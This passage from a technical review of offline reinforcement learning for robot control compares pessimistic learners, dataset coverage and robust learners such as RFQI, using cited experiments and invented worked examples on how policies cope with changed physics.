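Suppose the error rate is one in ten thousand and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. The policy then has about a 10 percent chance of making a mistake, on average about halfway through. If that mistake takes it into unfamiliar states for good, about 500 more mistakes follow, which works out to about 50 per episode when averaged over all episodes. The quadratic bound is 100. A policy that keeps the same low error rate in every state it reaches makes an average of 0.1 mistakes per episode.

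Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems produce quadratic growth, so no better general bound exists for plain cloning. Their algorithm, DAgger, runs the current policy, records the states it reaches, asks an expert for the correct action in each, and retrains on all the data collected so far.

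In their analysis, the extra cost over the episode is at most $uH\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u = 5$ and the numbers above, this bound is 0.5. If the expert can't recover either, for instance because the robot is already on the floor, $u$ can be as large as $H$ and the advantage disappears. A learner therefore gains from seeing its own mistakes only where the robot is physically able to recover from them.

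These bounds assume that the physics stays the same, so any deviation starts with the policy's own errors. Changed physics adds a source of deviation that remains even when $\epsilon$ is zero.

Continuous motor commands make the problem worse, because a learner can't match an expert's commands exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies policies learned only from recordings of an expert. It constructs systems that naturally damp out disturbances, but where the error of any smooth, deterministic policy of this kind still grows exponentially with the length of the task, relative to its error on the expert's own states. The result covers both behavior cloning and offline reinforcement learning, and the paper cites the CQL and IQL papers as examples of offline reinforcement learning.

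The proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using its expert data. Each system's expert keeps that system steady but would destabilize the other, so whatever the learner chooses, small errors grow in one of them. In a simulation of such a system, the error of standard behavior cloning grew substantially. Sending no commands did worse at first but eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system settled by itself.

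For systems that may be unstable, such as an upright robot, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from expert recordings can rule out exponential growth in its errors. They also prove that plain behavior cloning avoids most of this compounding if the expert's actions stabilize the system and the recordings are spread widely enough.

### Why an online agent sees more stumbles

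An online agent learns from its own mistakes during training. In the generic algorithms that Levine and colleagues describe, the agent acts with its current policy, adds the resulting transitions to its data, updates its value estimates and policy, and repeats. Early policies are bad, so a walking robot's early data contain many stumbles. If a leg swing keeps the robot up after a lurch, the agent raises its value estimate for that action and uses it more often.

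What an online agent can learn depends on the task. A HalfCheetah episode continues after a fall, so an agent that ends up on its back has a reason to learn to get up and run again. In Hopper and Walker2d, a fall ends the episode, so agents can learn to catch a stumble but not to rise from the floor. Online agents also usually explore by adding some randomness to their actions. The robot then executes commands that differ from the policy's preferred ones, much as it would with a mild motor fault, and the agent trains on the results.

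An offline learner sees only the stumbles in its log. A log from a fully trained controller may contain few, and the learner can't create more. Online experience is also limited, because it comes from nominal physics and many algorithms discard their oldest data as training continues. A weak knee could put the robot into postures that even its worst early attempts in training never produced. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, cite earlier experiments in which offline policies were more vulnerable than online ones to disturbed actions, as this argument would predict.

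### A push in one dimension

A small invented example makes it possible to follow the argument with numbers. Let $x$ be how far a robot leans from upright and $u$ the correcting command, with

$$x' = 1.2x + u$$

Without correction, the lean grows by 20 percent per step. The logged controller uses $u = -0.8x$, which leaves 40 percent of the lean after each step. The log covers leans of up to 0.1 in either direction, so its largest command is 0.08. Assume the trained network copies the controller perfectly within that range and, for larger leans, repeats the command it learned at the edge.

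Somebody pushes the robot to a lean of 0.3. The lean would grow by 0.06 in the next step, but the command takes away 0.08, so it falls to 0.28. It then falls to 0.256 and 0.227, and the robot is back inside the logged range seven steps after the push.

Suppose the physics changes so that the factor is 1.5 instead of 1.2. The same push now adds 0.15 per step while the command still removes only 0.08. The lean goes from 0.3 to 0.37, 0.475 and 0.633, and the robot falls. For a growth factor $g$ between 1 and 1.8, the robot recovers from any lean smaller than

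$$|x| < \frac{0.08}{g-1}$$

This limit is 0.4 when $g = 1.2$ and 0.16 when $g = 1.5$.

The policy still works at 1.5 if nobody pushes the robot. Inside the logged range, 70 percent of the lean remains after each step instead of 40 percent, so the robot still settles, but more slowly. An evaluation without pushes would show little wrong. The changed physics in this example shrinks the region from which the policy can return, but doesn't drive the robot out of the data. Above a factor of 1.8, the policy loses control even inside the logged range. At 1.9, for example, every lean grows by 10 percent per step.

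The outcome depends heavily on the assumption about larger leans. Suppose the network continues the straight line $u = -0.8x$ beyond the data instead of repeating the edge command. It then recovers from the same push under both kinds of physics:

| Step | Factor 1.2, edge command repeated | Factor 1.5, edge command repeated | Factor 1.2, straight line | Factor 1.5, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
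| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.370 | 0.120 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.256 | 0.475 | 0.048 | 0.147 |
| 3 | 0.227 | 0.633 | 0.019 | 0.103 |
| 4 | 0.193 | 0.869 | 0.008 | 0.072 |

The failure therefore requires both narrow data and a network that extrapolates badly. The straight line works here partly because the invented robot obeys a linear rule, and partly because its motor can deliver a command of 0.24, three times the largest in the log. A real leg may meet neither condition. Wider data would also help the network that repeats its edge command. If the log covered leans of up to 0.3, that command would be 0.24, and the robot could recover from leans of up to 0.48 at a factor of 1.5.

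An experiment in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) suggests that extrapolation matters on simulated robots too. The researchers ran a cloned policy in a situation where they knew it would fail. Every ten steps, they copied the simulation and let their imitation learner, DARP, take over in the copy. DARP still scored highly when it took over as late as about 80 percent of the way through the failing run in Hopper, and about halfway through in a block-stacking task. The cloned policy had therefore drifted into states from which a different learner could still recover. DARP's own developers ran this experiment, which covered two tasks and did not change the physics.

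### What pessimism adds to narrow data

Nothing in the one-dimensional example is specific to pessimism. Plain behavior cloning trains on the same logged states and would have the same trouble outside them. Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, describe cloning's weakness similarly, as small errors that drive a robot toward states its demonstrations cover poorly. Critics of pessimism therefore need to show that it adds harm beyond what narrow data causes.

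Ayabe and colleagues argue that pessimism does leave a policy unable to recover. They call conservative offline learning and robustness to action perturbations "incompatible", and support the claim with a lemma. Here $\epsilon$ now stands for the largest departure from the behavior policy that training allows. Suppose that good performance with a faulty motor requires commands further than $\epsilon$ from the behavior policy in some states. A method that enforces this limit can't generally be expected to learn those commands from the dataset alone. With the weak knee, the policy used to issue a command of 0.5. The motor now delivers 60 percent of what it receives, so the policy must issue 0.83 to get the same torque. If training allows departures of at most 0.2, the policy can't issue that command.

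The lemma is correct, but its proof relies on two obstacles at once, the limit on departures and a log that contains only healthy transitions. Removing the limit alone wouldn't help. If 0.5 was the best command with the healthy motor, then 0.83 would have overshot, and even a perfect value function learned from the log would rank it lower. The limit starts to matter only once the learner has data from the weak motor, because it then holds the policy back from 0.83 when the new data support that command. For this reason, Ayabe and colleagues start from a TD3+BC policy but drop the cloning penalty when they continue training online with disturbed actions.

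Proponents of this view also accept that offline training might be enough if the log contains the compensating commands. Even then, pessimism could do harm if those commands are rare, because conservative objectives such as CQL's discourage the policy from shifting probability toward rarely logged actions.

However, some pessimistic methods may make better use of whatever recoveries the log contains. Suppose it shows ten stumbles in almost the same posture, and the robot caught itself in two of them. Behavior cloning gives those two recoveries 20 percent of the weight. IQL weights each action by its advantage, so if a recovery is worth 1 and a fall 0, IQL with $\beta = 3$ gives them about 83 percent. Some pessimistic learners also have the survival instinct that Li and colleagues described.

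CQL, IQL and TD3+BC do not directly train policies for unseen states, but other methods try to. For example, *Back to the Manifold* (2022) adds a separate policy that steers the robot back toward the data, and *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) assigns lower values to unseen states than to familiar ones.

*RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark of 14 robust learning methods and 2 standard ones across 44 kinds of disturbance, offers some indirect evidence on whether pessimism does extra harm. Robust online methods generally improved more on their base algorithms than robust offline methods did, and most of the offline methods performed about the same as their base algorithms. *RobustRLlib* suggests that fixed datasets may not cover the tested disturbances well enough and that conservative updates may also limit the gains, but its comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. A direct test would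 train one policy with a pessimistic learner and another with behavior cloning on the same narrow log, then run both under the same changed physics.

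## The view that the dataset matters more than pessimism

That test would give both learners the same log. Researchers who hold a third view would rather vary the log, because they expect robustness to depend mainly on what the data contain and how the network generalizes to new states. They expect a robot to cope with a weak knee if its log contains stumbles and recoveries, and they think the choice between cloning and pessimism matters less. Their main evidence comes from experiments published between 2021 and 2024, and a smaller number of later studies test the same claims. Most of these experiments put policies into new states or new tasks without changing the physics.

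### Quality and coverage

*Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) describes an early version of the argument. A log needs good actions for the learner to copy, but the learner can outperform the controller that produced the log only if the log also contains actions the controller would not normally take.

*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) turned the two properties into numbers. Trajectory quality (TQ) places the average return $\bar g$ of the logged episodes on a scale between a random policy's log and an expert's. State-action coverage (SACo) counts the distinct state-action pairs $u$ in the log and divides by the count in a reference log of the same size:

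$$\text{TQ}(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{\bar g(\mathcal{D}) - \bar g(\mathcal{D}_{\text{random}})}{\bar g(\mathcal{D}_{\text{expert}}) - \bar g(\mathcal{D}_{\text{random}})}, \qquad \text{SACo}(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{u(\mathcal{D})}{u(\mathcal{D}_{\text{ref}})}$$

The reference log holds everything an online agent recorded while learning the task. If a random policy earns 20, an expert earns 100 and the logged episodes average 60, then TQ is 0.5.

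The researchers built 150 logs from six small games and control tasks. Each log came from a random policy, an expert, a mixture of the two, an expert that acted at random a fifth of the time, or an online agent's whole training history. Expert logs had the highest quality but low coverage. The researchers then trained nine algorithms five times on each log, for a total of 6,750 policies. Behavior cloning did well only on logs with high quality. DQN, a standard Q-learning method without pessimism, and its variants needed high coverage. BCQ, CQL and a similar constrained method called CRR did well when either quality or coverage was high, or when both were moderate.

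All six tasks were deterministic and had few possible actions, so counting distinct state-action pairs made sense. A robot with continuous motor commands almost never repeats a pair exactly. The study also defines a "state-dynamics shift", in which the same action in the same state leads to a different next state, but its experiments ran each policy in the environment that produced the log.

Later work in other fields found coverage more important than quality. In mean field games, which model very large populations of interacting agents, *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024) reports that performance correlated strongly with coverage and more weakly with quality, except in purely expert or purely random logs. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) reports that performance in job scheduling also depended mainly on coverage. It attributes this to a reward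 that matches the objective exactly and to logged episodes of equal length. Episodes in Hopper and Walker2d vary in length, so the result may not carry over to them.

### Where a trained policy goes wrong

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) investigated where offline learning fails. The value function may be wrong, the learner may make poor use of a good value function, or the policy may act badly in states it meets only at test time.

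To separate the first two causes, they trained the value function and the policy on different amounts of data to see which one limited performance. Their 15,488 training runs covered eight walking, maze and manipulation tasks, and combined three ways of learning values with three ways of turning values into a policy. The first policy method was the weighted cloning that IQL uses. The second, DDPG+BC, maximizes the value function with a cloning penalty, much like TD3+BC. The third samples actions from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest value.

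How a method turned values into a policy often mattered more than how it learned the values. DDPG+BC matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of 16 settings. With IQL's value function, on a walking dataset collected by agents exploring without a task, DDPG+BC scored 191 and weighted cloning 99. On the standard medium dataset for Hopper, the two were level at 52 and 53. Park and colleagues explain that weighted cloning can only blend actions in the dataset, while DDPG+BC can move slightly beyond them. Weighted cloning may also rely on very few transitions, because a transition with weight $e^{10}$ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight $e^2$.

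All three ways of building the policy in this part of the study keep it close to the logged data, and Park and colleagues tuned the strength of that constraint separately for each amount of data, so the results don't show that pessimism is unimportant. With DDPG+BC in a maze task, the strength of the cloning penalty determined whether more policy data or more value data helped.

The other part of the study concerns states outside the log. Park and colleagues took IQL policies trained offline on six maze, kitchen and robot-hand tasks and let them continue learning online. Throughout, they measured how far each policy's actions were from those of a strong expert policy $\pi^*$:

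$$\text{error} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[(\pi(s)-\pi^*(s))^2\right]$$

Park and colleagues averaged this error over the states used in training, over held-out states from the same log, and over the states that the policy itself visited. In many tasks, online practice left the first two averages flat and reduced only the third, which was the best predictor of return. They conclude that offline methods may already learn about as well as they can within the log, and that performance depends largely on how the policy generalizes to the states it reaches. They acknowledge that the measure penalizes a policy for choosing a different but equally good action.

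The network's inputs also affected generalization. Park and colleagues cloned two policies for a maze task from the same data, one using ordinary position coordinates and the other using a reversible transformation of them. The two made almost identical errors on logged states but performed very differently, because one acted better in the states it reached at test time.

The learned value function can help in those states too. One method that Park and colleagues tested, called OPEX, adjusts each action while the policy runs:

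$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

The step moves the action in the direction that raises $Q$ fastest, and $\beta$ sets the step size. This method and a related one improved on plain IQL in many of eight tasks, so the value function contained useful information that the policy hadn't learned. If a knee motor weakened, however, $Q$ would still describe the healthy motor.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls generalization to new states the main bottleneck for offline methods. It cites Park and colleagues for the claim, so it isn't independent confirmation.

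### Why a noisy log can teach more than a clean one

If the main problem is unfamiliar states, a log that covers more states should help even if its actions are worse. Park and colleagues tested this by adding different amounts of noise to an expert's actions while recording. In a maze task and a pen-handling task, IQL generally did better with the noisier, broader data. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* likewise attributes better robustness to disturbed actions to the broader coverage of medium and medium-expert logs.

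The invented robot from the previous section shows why. Its lean follows $x' = 1.2x + u$, its controller uses $u = -0.8x$, and the clean log covers leans of up to 0.1. Suppose engineers add a random error of up to 0.15 in either direction to every command while recording. The errors push the robot to leans of nearly 0.25, and the log records the controller's correction at each lean, which is about 0.2 at the largest leans. Behavior cloning averages out the random errors and learns these corrections.

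With the wider log, the network repeats a command of 0.2 for larger leans, up from 0.08. At a growth factor of 1.5, the robot can recover from leans of up to 0.4 instead of 0.16, even though the engineers recorded the whole log under nominal physics.

Noise can also be mistakes in the logged commands. Suppose that at a lean of 0.2, three quarters of the commands push 0.16 in the right direction and one quarter push 0.16 in the wrong one. Behavior cloning averages them into a correction of 0.08. At a factor of 1.2 the lean shrinks to 0.16, but at 1.5 it grows to 0.22. If a wrong push is worth one unit less than a right one, IQL with $\beta = 3$ would issue a correction of about 0.155, and the lean would shrink at both factors. In this case the learner needs the rewards to benefit from the extra data.

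Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, studied this difference in theory and experiment. They measure the match between a log and the best policy by $C^*$, the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a state and how often that pair appears in the log. A log recorded by the best policy itself has $C^* = 1$. For tasks in which an episode earns at most 1, they bound how far each learner can fall short of the best return. Up to constant factors, the bounds are:

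$$\text{BC:}\;\; \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|\mathcal{S}|H\iota}{N} \qquad\quad \text{conservative RL:}\;\; \sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H\iota}{N}} + \frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H\iota}{N}$$

$H$ is the effective length of the task, $1/(1-\gamma)$, $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, $N$ is the number of logged transitions, and $\iota$ stands for logarithmic terms. As the log grows, both terms for the conservative learner shrink toward zero, but the first term for BC doesn't shrink. With $C^* = 1.01$ and $H = 100$, that BC term is already 0.5, half the largest possible return.

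With a perfectly clean expert log, neither learner has a theoretical advantage. Kumar, Hong and colleagues prove that for $C^* = 1$, every learner loses about $|\mathcal{S}|H/N$ on some task, and cloning reaches that limit up to logarithmic terms. The loss comes from states missing from the log. If a noisy log sufficiently covers everything the best policy does often, the bound on the conservative learner's loss can grow with $\sqrt{H}$, while the bound for cloning on the same amount of expert data grows with $H$.

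Their experiments with a simulated robot arm showed large effects. In each task the arm must complete a chain of steps, such as opening a drawer and grasping an object, and is rewarded only for success. The noisy log was as large as the expert log and contained failed attempts by a noisy scripted controller. The scores are percentages.

| Task | BC, expert log | Untuned CQL, expert log | Tuned CQL, expert log | CQL, noisy log |
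|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Open, grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |

On the expert log, replacing BC with tuned CQL added between 9 and 32 points. Replacing the expert log with the noisy one added another 41 to 62 points. Changing the dataset made the larger difference in all three tasks, which favors the third view.

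The comparison doesn't include BC trained on the noisy log, so it can't show how much of the gain was possible without a value function. A smaller grid-world experiment suggests that cloning would have gained less. When Kumar, Hong and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of random behavior into the grid-world data, the offline learners did much better than every version of cloning, including those that used rewards.

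The analysis by Kumar, Hong and colleagues also suggests that results on manipulation may make offline learning look better than it would on other tasks. Offline learning does well compared with cloning when few states are critical, meaning that many different actions are good enough in most states. An arm that approaches an object from a slightly wrong angle can usually try again. For a robot on one leg, a larger share of states may be critical, as in the cliff-edge grid world they used as a contrast.

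### New levels of familiar games

In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) tested offline learners on unseen levels of Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that generates new levels automatically. The learners trained on a million transitions recorded by expert online agents on 200 levels of each game, then played 100 new levels. The online agents, trained with an algorithm called PPO, also played unseen levels.

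BC outperformed BCQ, CQL and IQL on both the old and the new levels, and every offline method did worse than PPO on both. BC stayed ahead when half of the data came from a weaker agent, although offline RL methods usually beat BC on such data when they train and play on a single level, as Mediratta and colleagues confirmed in a separate experiment. On the mixed data, the average drop from old levels to new ones was similar for all methods. The pessimistic learners therefore did worse on new levels mainly because they had learned the training levels less well, so the result is only weak evidence that pessimism itself harms generalization.

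The data had a clearer effect. When Mediratta and colleagues kept the log at one million transitions but spread it over more levels, from 200 up to 100,000, all the offline methods they tested did substantially better on new levels. Increasing the log from one million to ten million transitions from the same 200 levels helped only slightly. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent follows written instructions, BC also scored higher on average than CQL and BCQ on new instructions.

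These experiments tested new levels and tasks, not changed physics. A new level has different walls and enemies, but the character moves and jumps as before. This is like putting a walking robot in an unfamiliar room, whereas a change in physics, such as a weak knee, alters what the robot's own commands do.

Later studies only partly reproduce these results. In a bachelor's thesis, *Multi-task Offline Reinforcement Learning with CQL*, Lipinskas (2024) trained BC and CQL on 40 layouts of a small four-room grid and found no consistent winner. More varied data helped again, but so did a larger amount of data. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) again tested on unseen Procgen levels, using a learner that builds a model of the game from logged data and practices in it, concentrating on the most informative imagined situations. It did better than existing offline methods in all seven games tested,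 which fits the idea that a wider range of experience helps. However, there were only three runs per method, and the comparison changed the learner as well as the experience.

### What pessimism still decides

Defenders of pessimism reply that a varied log contains good and bad behavior, so the learner has to choose between them, and the pessimistic term affects which behaviors the policy keeps. In the 150-log study, BCQ, CQL and CRR coped with a wider range of logs than BC or DQN. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) reports a similar contrast. DQN performed poorly on some logs full of good episodes until the researchers made those logs cover more transitions, while CQL learned well from good episodes with or without the added coverage. The paper attributes CQL's success to its pessimism.

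The amount of pessimism matters as well. Suppose a log contains two reactions to a stumble, one used 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. The CQL penalty derived by Kumar and colleagues is 0.11 for always choosing the common reaction and 9 for always choosing the rare one. With a penalty weight of 0.05, switching entirely to the rare reaction is better only if its value is more than about 0.44 higher. A tenth of that weight would lower the threshold to about 0.04. Two engineers using the same log but different weights could therefore train robots that react differently to a stumble.

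Some recent evidence conflicts with this view. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) studies agents that adapt to a new task by reading a record of their earlier attempts. Methods that learned values needed fewer recorded histories per task than one that imitated the learning process. On one group of tasks, however, plain DQN outperformed the offline methods designed to prevent overestimation, which surprised the researchers.

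Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, offer a way to reconcile the two positions. They argue that the pattern of the pessimism matters more than its amount, and that the dataset's coverage determines the pattern. They test this on a two-jointed arm that must bring its hand to the center of a circle. The shoulder sits at one of four points on the circle during training and anywhere on it during testing. A good policy treats all these positions alike, apart from the rotation.

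Suppose the log contains only clockwise swings for one shoulder position and only counterclockwise swings for another. A pessimistic learner then lowers its value estimates for different swings in the two positions, and the network may learn a difference between the positions that doesn't exist. If the log covers the same swings in all four positions, the learner lowers its estimates for the same swings in each. Weltevrede and colleagues prove, for very wide networks and under strict assumptions, that such an even pattern can allow perfect generalization however strong the pessimism is. They also prove that mild but uneven pessimism can do worse than strong, even pessimism.

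In the arm task, networks were trained directly on artificially pessimistic values, 50 times for each setting. When the pessimism followed an even pattern, performance on new positions stayed near the best possible once pessimism passed a certain level, even when the values were too low by ten times the maximum return. When the pattern was uneven, performance on new positions fell as pessimism increased. In a further test with IQL and CQL, policies generalized best with a training term that makes them respond consistently to rotated copies of a state, which worked better than adding rotated copies to the log.

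The approach depends on knowing which situations are equivalent. Engineers can rotate a recorded arm movement and know the result is still correct, but to turn a healthy robot's recording into a weak-kneed one, they need a model of how the weak knee behaves. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats incomplete coverage and changed dynamics as separate problems. It describes incomplete coverage as a continuing practical bottleneck, and adds that the dynamics may change after recording, so that the best actions in the log are no longer the best.

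## Whether guarding against missing data guards against changed physics

The protective view relies on a worst-case guarantee that covers only the models in the learner's uncertainty set. The set that Ni and colleagues derived for learners such as BCQ and IQL keeps the results of logged actions fixed, but changes in gravity, friction or motor strength alter those results too.

If the motor weakens, a torque that always moved the knee ten degrees in the log might move it only six. The real robot is then outside the set, and the lower bound on the policy's return no longer holds.

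### A sound choice on the wrong ground

In an invented example, a robot carries parcels across a yard and has a log recorded on dry ground. The log contains two ways of crossing. "Fast" gives a reward of 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and it fails 5 percent of the time, so its average reward is 9.5. "Slow" gives 7 and fails 1 percent of the time, so its average is 6.93. The robot could also sprint, which nobody has tried. The Q-network estimates that sprinting would average 12, but the true average is 4.

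A learner without pessimism picks sprint and earns 4. A pessimistic learner lowers its estimate for the untried action, picks fast and earns 9.5. Fast is the best choice on dry ground.

When rain makes the ground slippery, crossing fast fails half the time and has an expected return of 5, while crossing slowly fails 5 percent of the time and has an expected return of 6.65. The pessimistic learner still crosses fast, although that is now the worse of the two logged actions. It retains 53 percent of its dry-ground return, whereas a robot that always crossed slowly would retain 96 percent.

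A learner that scored each logged action by the worse of the two grounds would compare 5 with 6.65 and pick slow. It would earn 2.57 less per crossing on dry ground, and would do better on average only if the ground were slippery more than about 61 percent of the time. Whether this kind of robustness is worth the loss on dry ground depends on how much the operator cares about slippery ground.

Pessimism can still lead to the robust action if that action happens to be common in the log. If the log contained only slow crossings, any pessimistic learner would choose slow, as would behavior cloning, and the robustness of both would come from the operator's caution. A log with nine slow crossings for every fast one can have a similar effect, because the CQL penalty falls mainly on the rarely logged action. With a penalty weight above about 0.29, always choosing slow scores higher than always choosing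 fast, despite its lower return on dry ground.

More data can remove this accidental protection. Suppose a learner subtracts $20/\sqrt{N}$ from the value of an action that appears $N$ times in the log. With 10,000 slow crossings and 25 fast ones, slow scores 6.73 and fast scores 5.5, so the learner picks slow. If the engineers record 400 fast crossings instead of 25, fast scores 8.5 and the learner switches to it. The penalty measures the learner's uncertainty about dry ground, so recording more crossings there shrinks it without changing the effect of rain.

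Model-based learners such as RAMBO are a partial exception, because their sets allow small changes in the logged transitions. These sets could cover the rain if engineers made the tolerance wide enough. But the tolerance is meant to cover errors in fitting the model to the log, and those errors can be very small for a good model of dry ground.

### Adding a worst case over the physics

Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, built a learner whose worst case does include the logged transitions. The learner, robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), uses a log from nominal physics only. For each state and action, its uncertainty set contains every transition rule within a total variation distance $\rho$ of the nominal one, so each rule moves at most a share $\rho$ of the probability to other next states.

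The robust update changes only the target in Q-learning. The ordinary target is $r+\gamma V(s')$, where $V(s')$ is the value of the best available action in the next state. RFQI uses

$$r + \gamma\Big[(1-\rho)\,g(s,a) - \max\{g(s,a)-V(s'),\,0\}\Big]$$

where $g$ is an extra network that RFQI trains to make the bracket as large as possible on average. The formula assumes a fail state in which the robot earns nothing forever, such as a collapsed robot that can't get up. The worst rule in the set then takes a share $\rho$ of the probability away from the best next states and gives it to the fail state. For the fast crossing with $\rho = 0.5$, and ignoring the discount, the best value of $g$ is 10. A successful crossing then contributes 5 and a failed one −5, for an average of 4.5. This is what fast would earn if it failed 55 percent of the time instead of 5. The formula needs only the next states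 in the log, so RFQI can take this worst case without any data from changed physics.

Panaganti and colleagues compared RFQI with a "non-robust" baseline that they call FQI, for fitted Q-iteration. Textbook FQI has no pessimism, but they ran a neural-network version based on BCQ and the closely related Pessimistic Q-learning, with the latter's filtering threshold set to zero. RFQI uses the same design and adds two steps, which train $g$ and compute the new target. Both learners therefore choose among actions close to the logged ones, which makes them pessimistic about missing data, but only RFQI adds a worst case over physics. If pessimism about missing data were enough, the two learners would lose about the same amount when the physics changed.

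The experiments used three kinds of log:

- For CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, the log has 100,000 transitions from a PPO agent that acted at random 30 percent of the time.
- For Hopper, Panaganti and colleagues recorded a "mixed" log of a million transitions from a SAC agent, again with 30 percent random actions. This agent's training had included experience with the motor range cut to 85 percent of normal.
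- For Hopper and HalfCheetah, they also used the standard D4RL medium logs.

At test time they changed one property at a time. In CartPole they changed the pushing force (normally 10) and the pole length (normally 0.5), and in separate tests they replaced some actions with random ones, a kind of disturbance Ayabe and colleagues also study. With the mixed Hopper log they changed the motor range and the stiffness of the foot and leg joints, and again disturbed the actions. With the medium Hopper log they changed gravity, joint damping and joint friction. In HalfCheetah they changed joint stiffness and the range of the back motors. They averaged their results over 20 training runs. The table gives the returns they single out.

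| Log | Change at test time | FQI (BCQ) | RFQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed | Foot joint stiffness raised from 0 to 15 | about 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Hopper, medium | Joint damping changed by 30 percent | about 1,400 | 3,000 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | One joint or motor setting changed by more than 50 percent | 4,300 | about 5,500 |

In CartPole, RFQI earned 75 percent more than FQI when each action had a 40 percent chance of being disturbed. In the damping test, RFQI's return of 3,000 was almost the same as its return on the unchanged robot. BCQ's restriction to familiar actions did not give FQI the same protection. This is the clearest evidence that caution about missing data does not fully protect a policy against changed physics.

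With the medium logs, RFQI and FQI performed about the same when Panaganti and colleagues changed Hopper's motor range or thigh stiffness, or HalfCheetah's joint damping or friction. They suggest that the data may not represent these parameters well enough. With the mixed Hopper log, RFQI did handle changes in motor range, the change most like a weak knee, better than FQI. The agent that produced that log had encountered a reduced motor range in training, which may have helped, although the two logs also differ in how many random actions they contain. This fits the view that the dataset matters as much as the training rule.

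RFQI was also more robust than the online agent DQN in CartPole, where it performed similarly to a "soft-robust" version of DQN trained online on several versions of the physics. In Hopper, the online agent TD3 did well near nominal physics but lost more performance than RFQI as the changes grew. An offline policy can therefore be more robust than an online one, but RFQI guards against both missing data and changed physics. Panaganti and colleagues did not include behavior cloning, so their results don't show whether BCQ's pessimism was any better than copying the log.

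### What the radius covers

Panaganti and colleagues chose the radius $\rho$ by grid search over values from 0.2 to 0.6. The best value was 0.5 in CartPole and Hopper and 0.3 in HalfCheetah. They also picked the better of two sets of learning rates. Scoring a radius requires running the resulting policy on the robot or in a simulator. An engineer who has only the log can't do this and might choose a worse radius, so the published gains probably show RFQI at its best.

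The formal guarantee also doesn't cover all of these tests. The MuJoCo simulator computes each next state without randomness, so with a stiffer joint, the same command in the same posture leads to a slightly different next posture every time. The total variation distance between the nominal rule and the new one is therefore 1, however small the difference in posture, and a set with radius 0.5 doesn't contain the stiffer robot. The set does contain a cart that carries out a random action 40 percent of the time. That cart still reaches the nominal next state at least 60 percent of the time, so the distance is at most 0.4.

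RFQI's success outside its own set therefore needs another explanation. In a simulator without randomness, and if the networks fit perfectly, the robust target simplifies to

$$r + \gamma(1-\rho)V(s')$$

This is ordinary Q-learning with a smaller discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the smaller factor is about 0.5, so a reward three steps away counts for 12 percent of an immediate one instead of 97 percent. The learner plans as if the robot had an even chance of collapsing at every step. This short horizon might make a policy depend less on predictions that go wrong when the physics changes. This is only a possible explanation, because the experiments did not compare RFQI with BCQ at a lower discount factor.

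The yard example shows a further problem with using one radius for all actions. For a radius $\rho$, the worst-case value of fast is $10(0.95-\rho)$ and that of slow is $7(0.99-\rho)$, so fast has the higher value until $\rho$ reaches about 0.86. At $\rho = 0.5$, the values are 4.5 for fast and 3.43 for slow, so this robust learner picks fast, just like the pessimistic one. Its set contains the rainy yard, but also an imaginary yard in which slow crossings fail half the time. The learner that picked slow earlier used a more precise set, based on the fact that rain affects fast crossings far more than slow ones. The dry log doesn't contain this fact, so the engineers would have to supply it or record some crossings in the rain.

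### Later tests of robust offline learners

Later experiments support using a robust update, but not always RFQI itself. In *DR-SAC*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added a worst case over transitions to SAC and trained it on fixed logs. They defined the set of possible transitions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Their baselines included RFQI, FQI, CQL and ordinary SAC. Their version of SAC trains several Q-networks and takes the smallest estimate, which is a form of pessimism because the networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar actions. Comparing SAC with DR-SAC therefore again isolates the effect of guarding against changed physics.

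The size of that effect varied between tasks. In a lunar landing task with engine power changed by 20 percent, DR-SAC earned 240 on average, while the other algorithms earned less than 180. With power reduced by 30 percent, it earned 9.8 times as much as SAC. The gap was proportionally much smaller in HalfCheetah, where DR-SAC stayed above 6,300 and SAC fell below 5,950 when the damping of the back joints changed by up to 50 percent.

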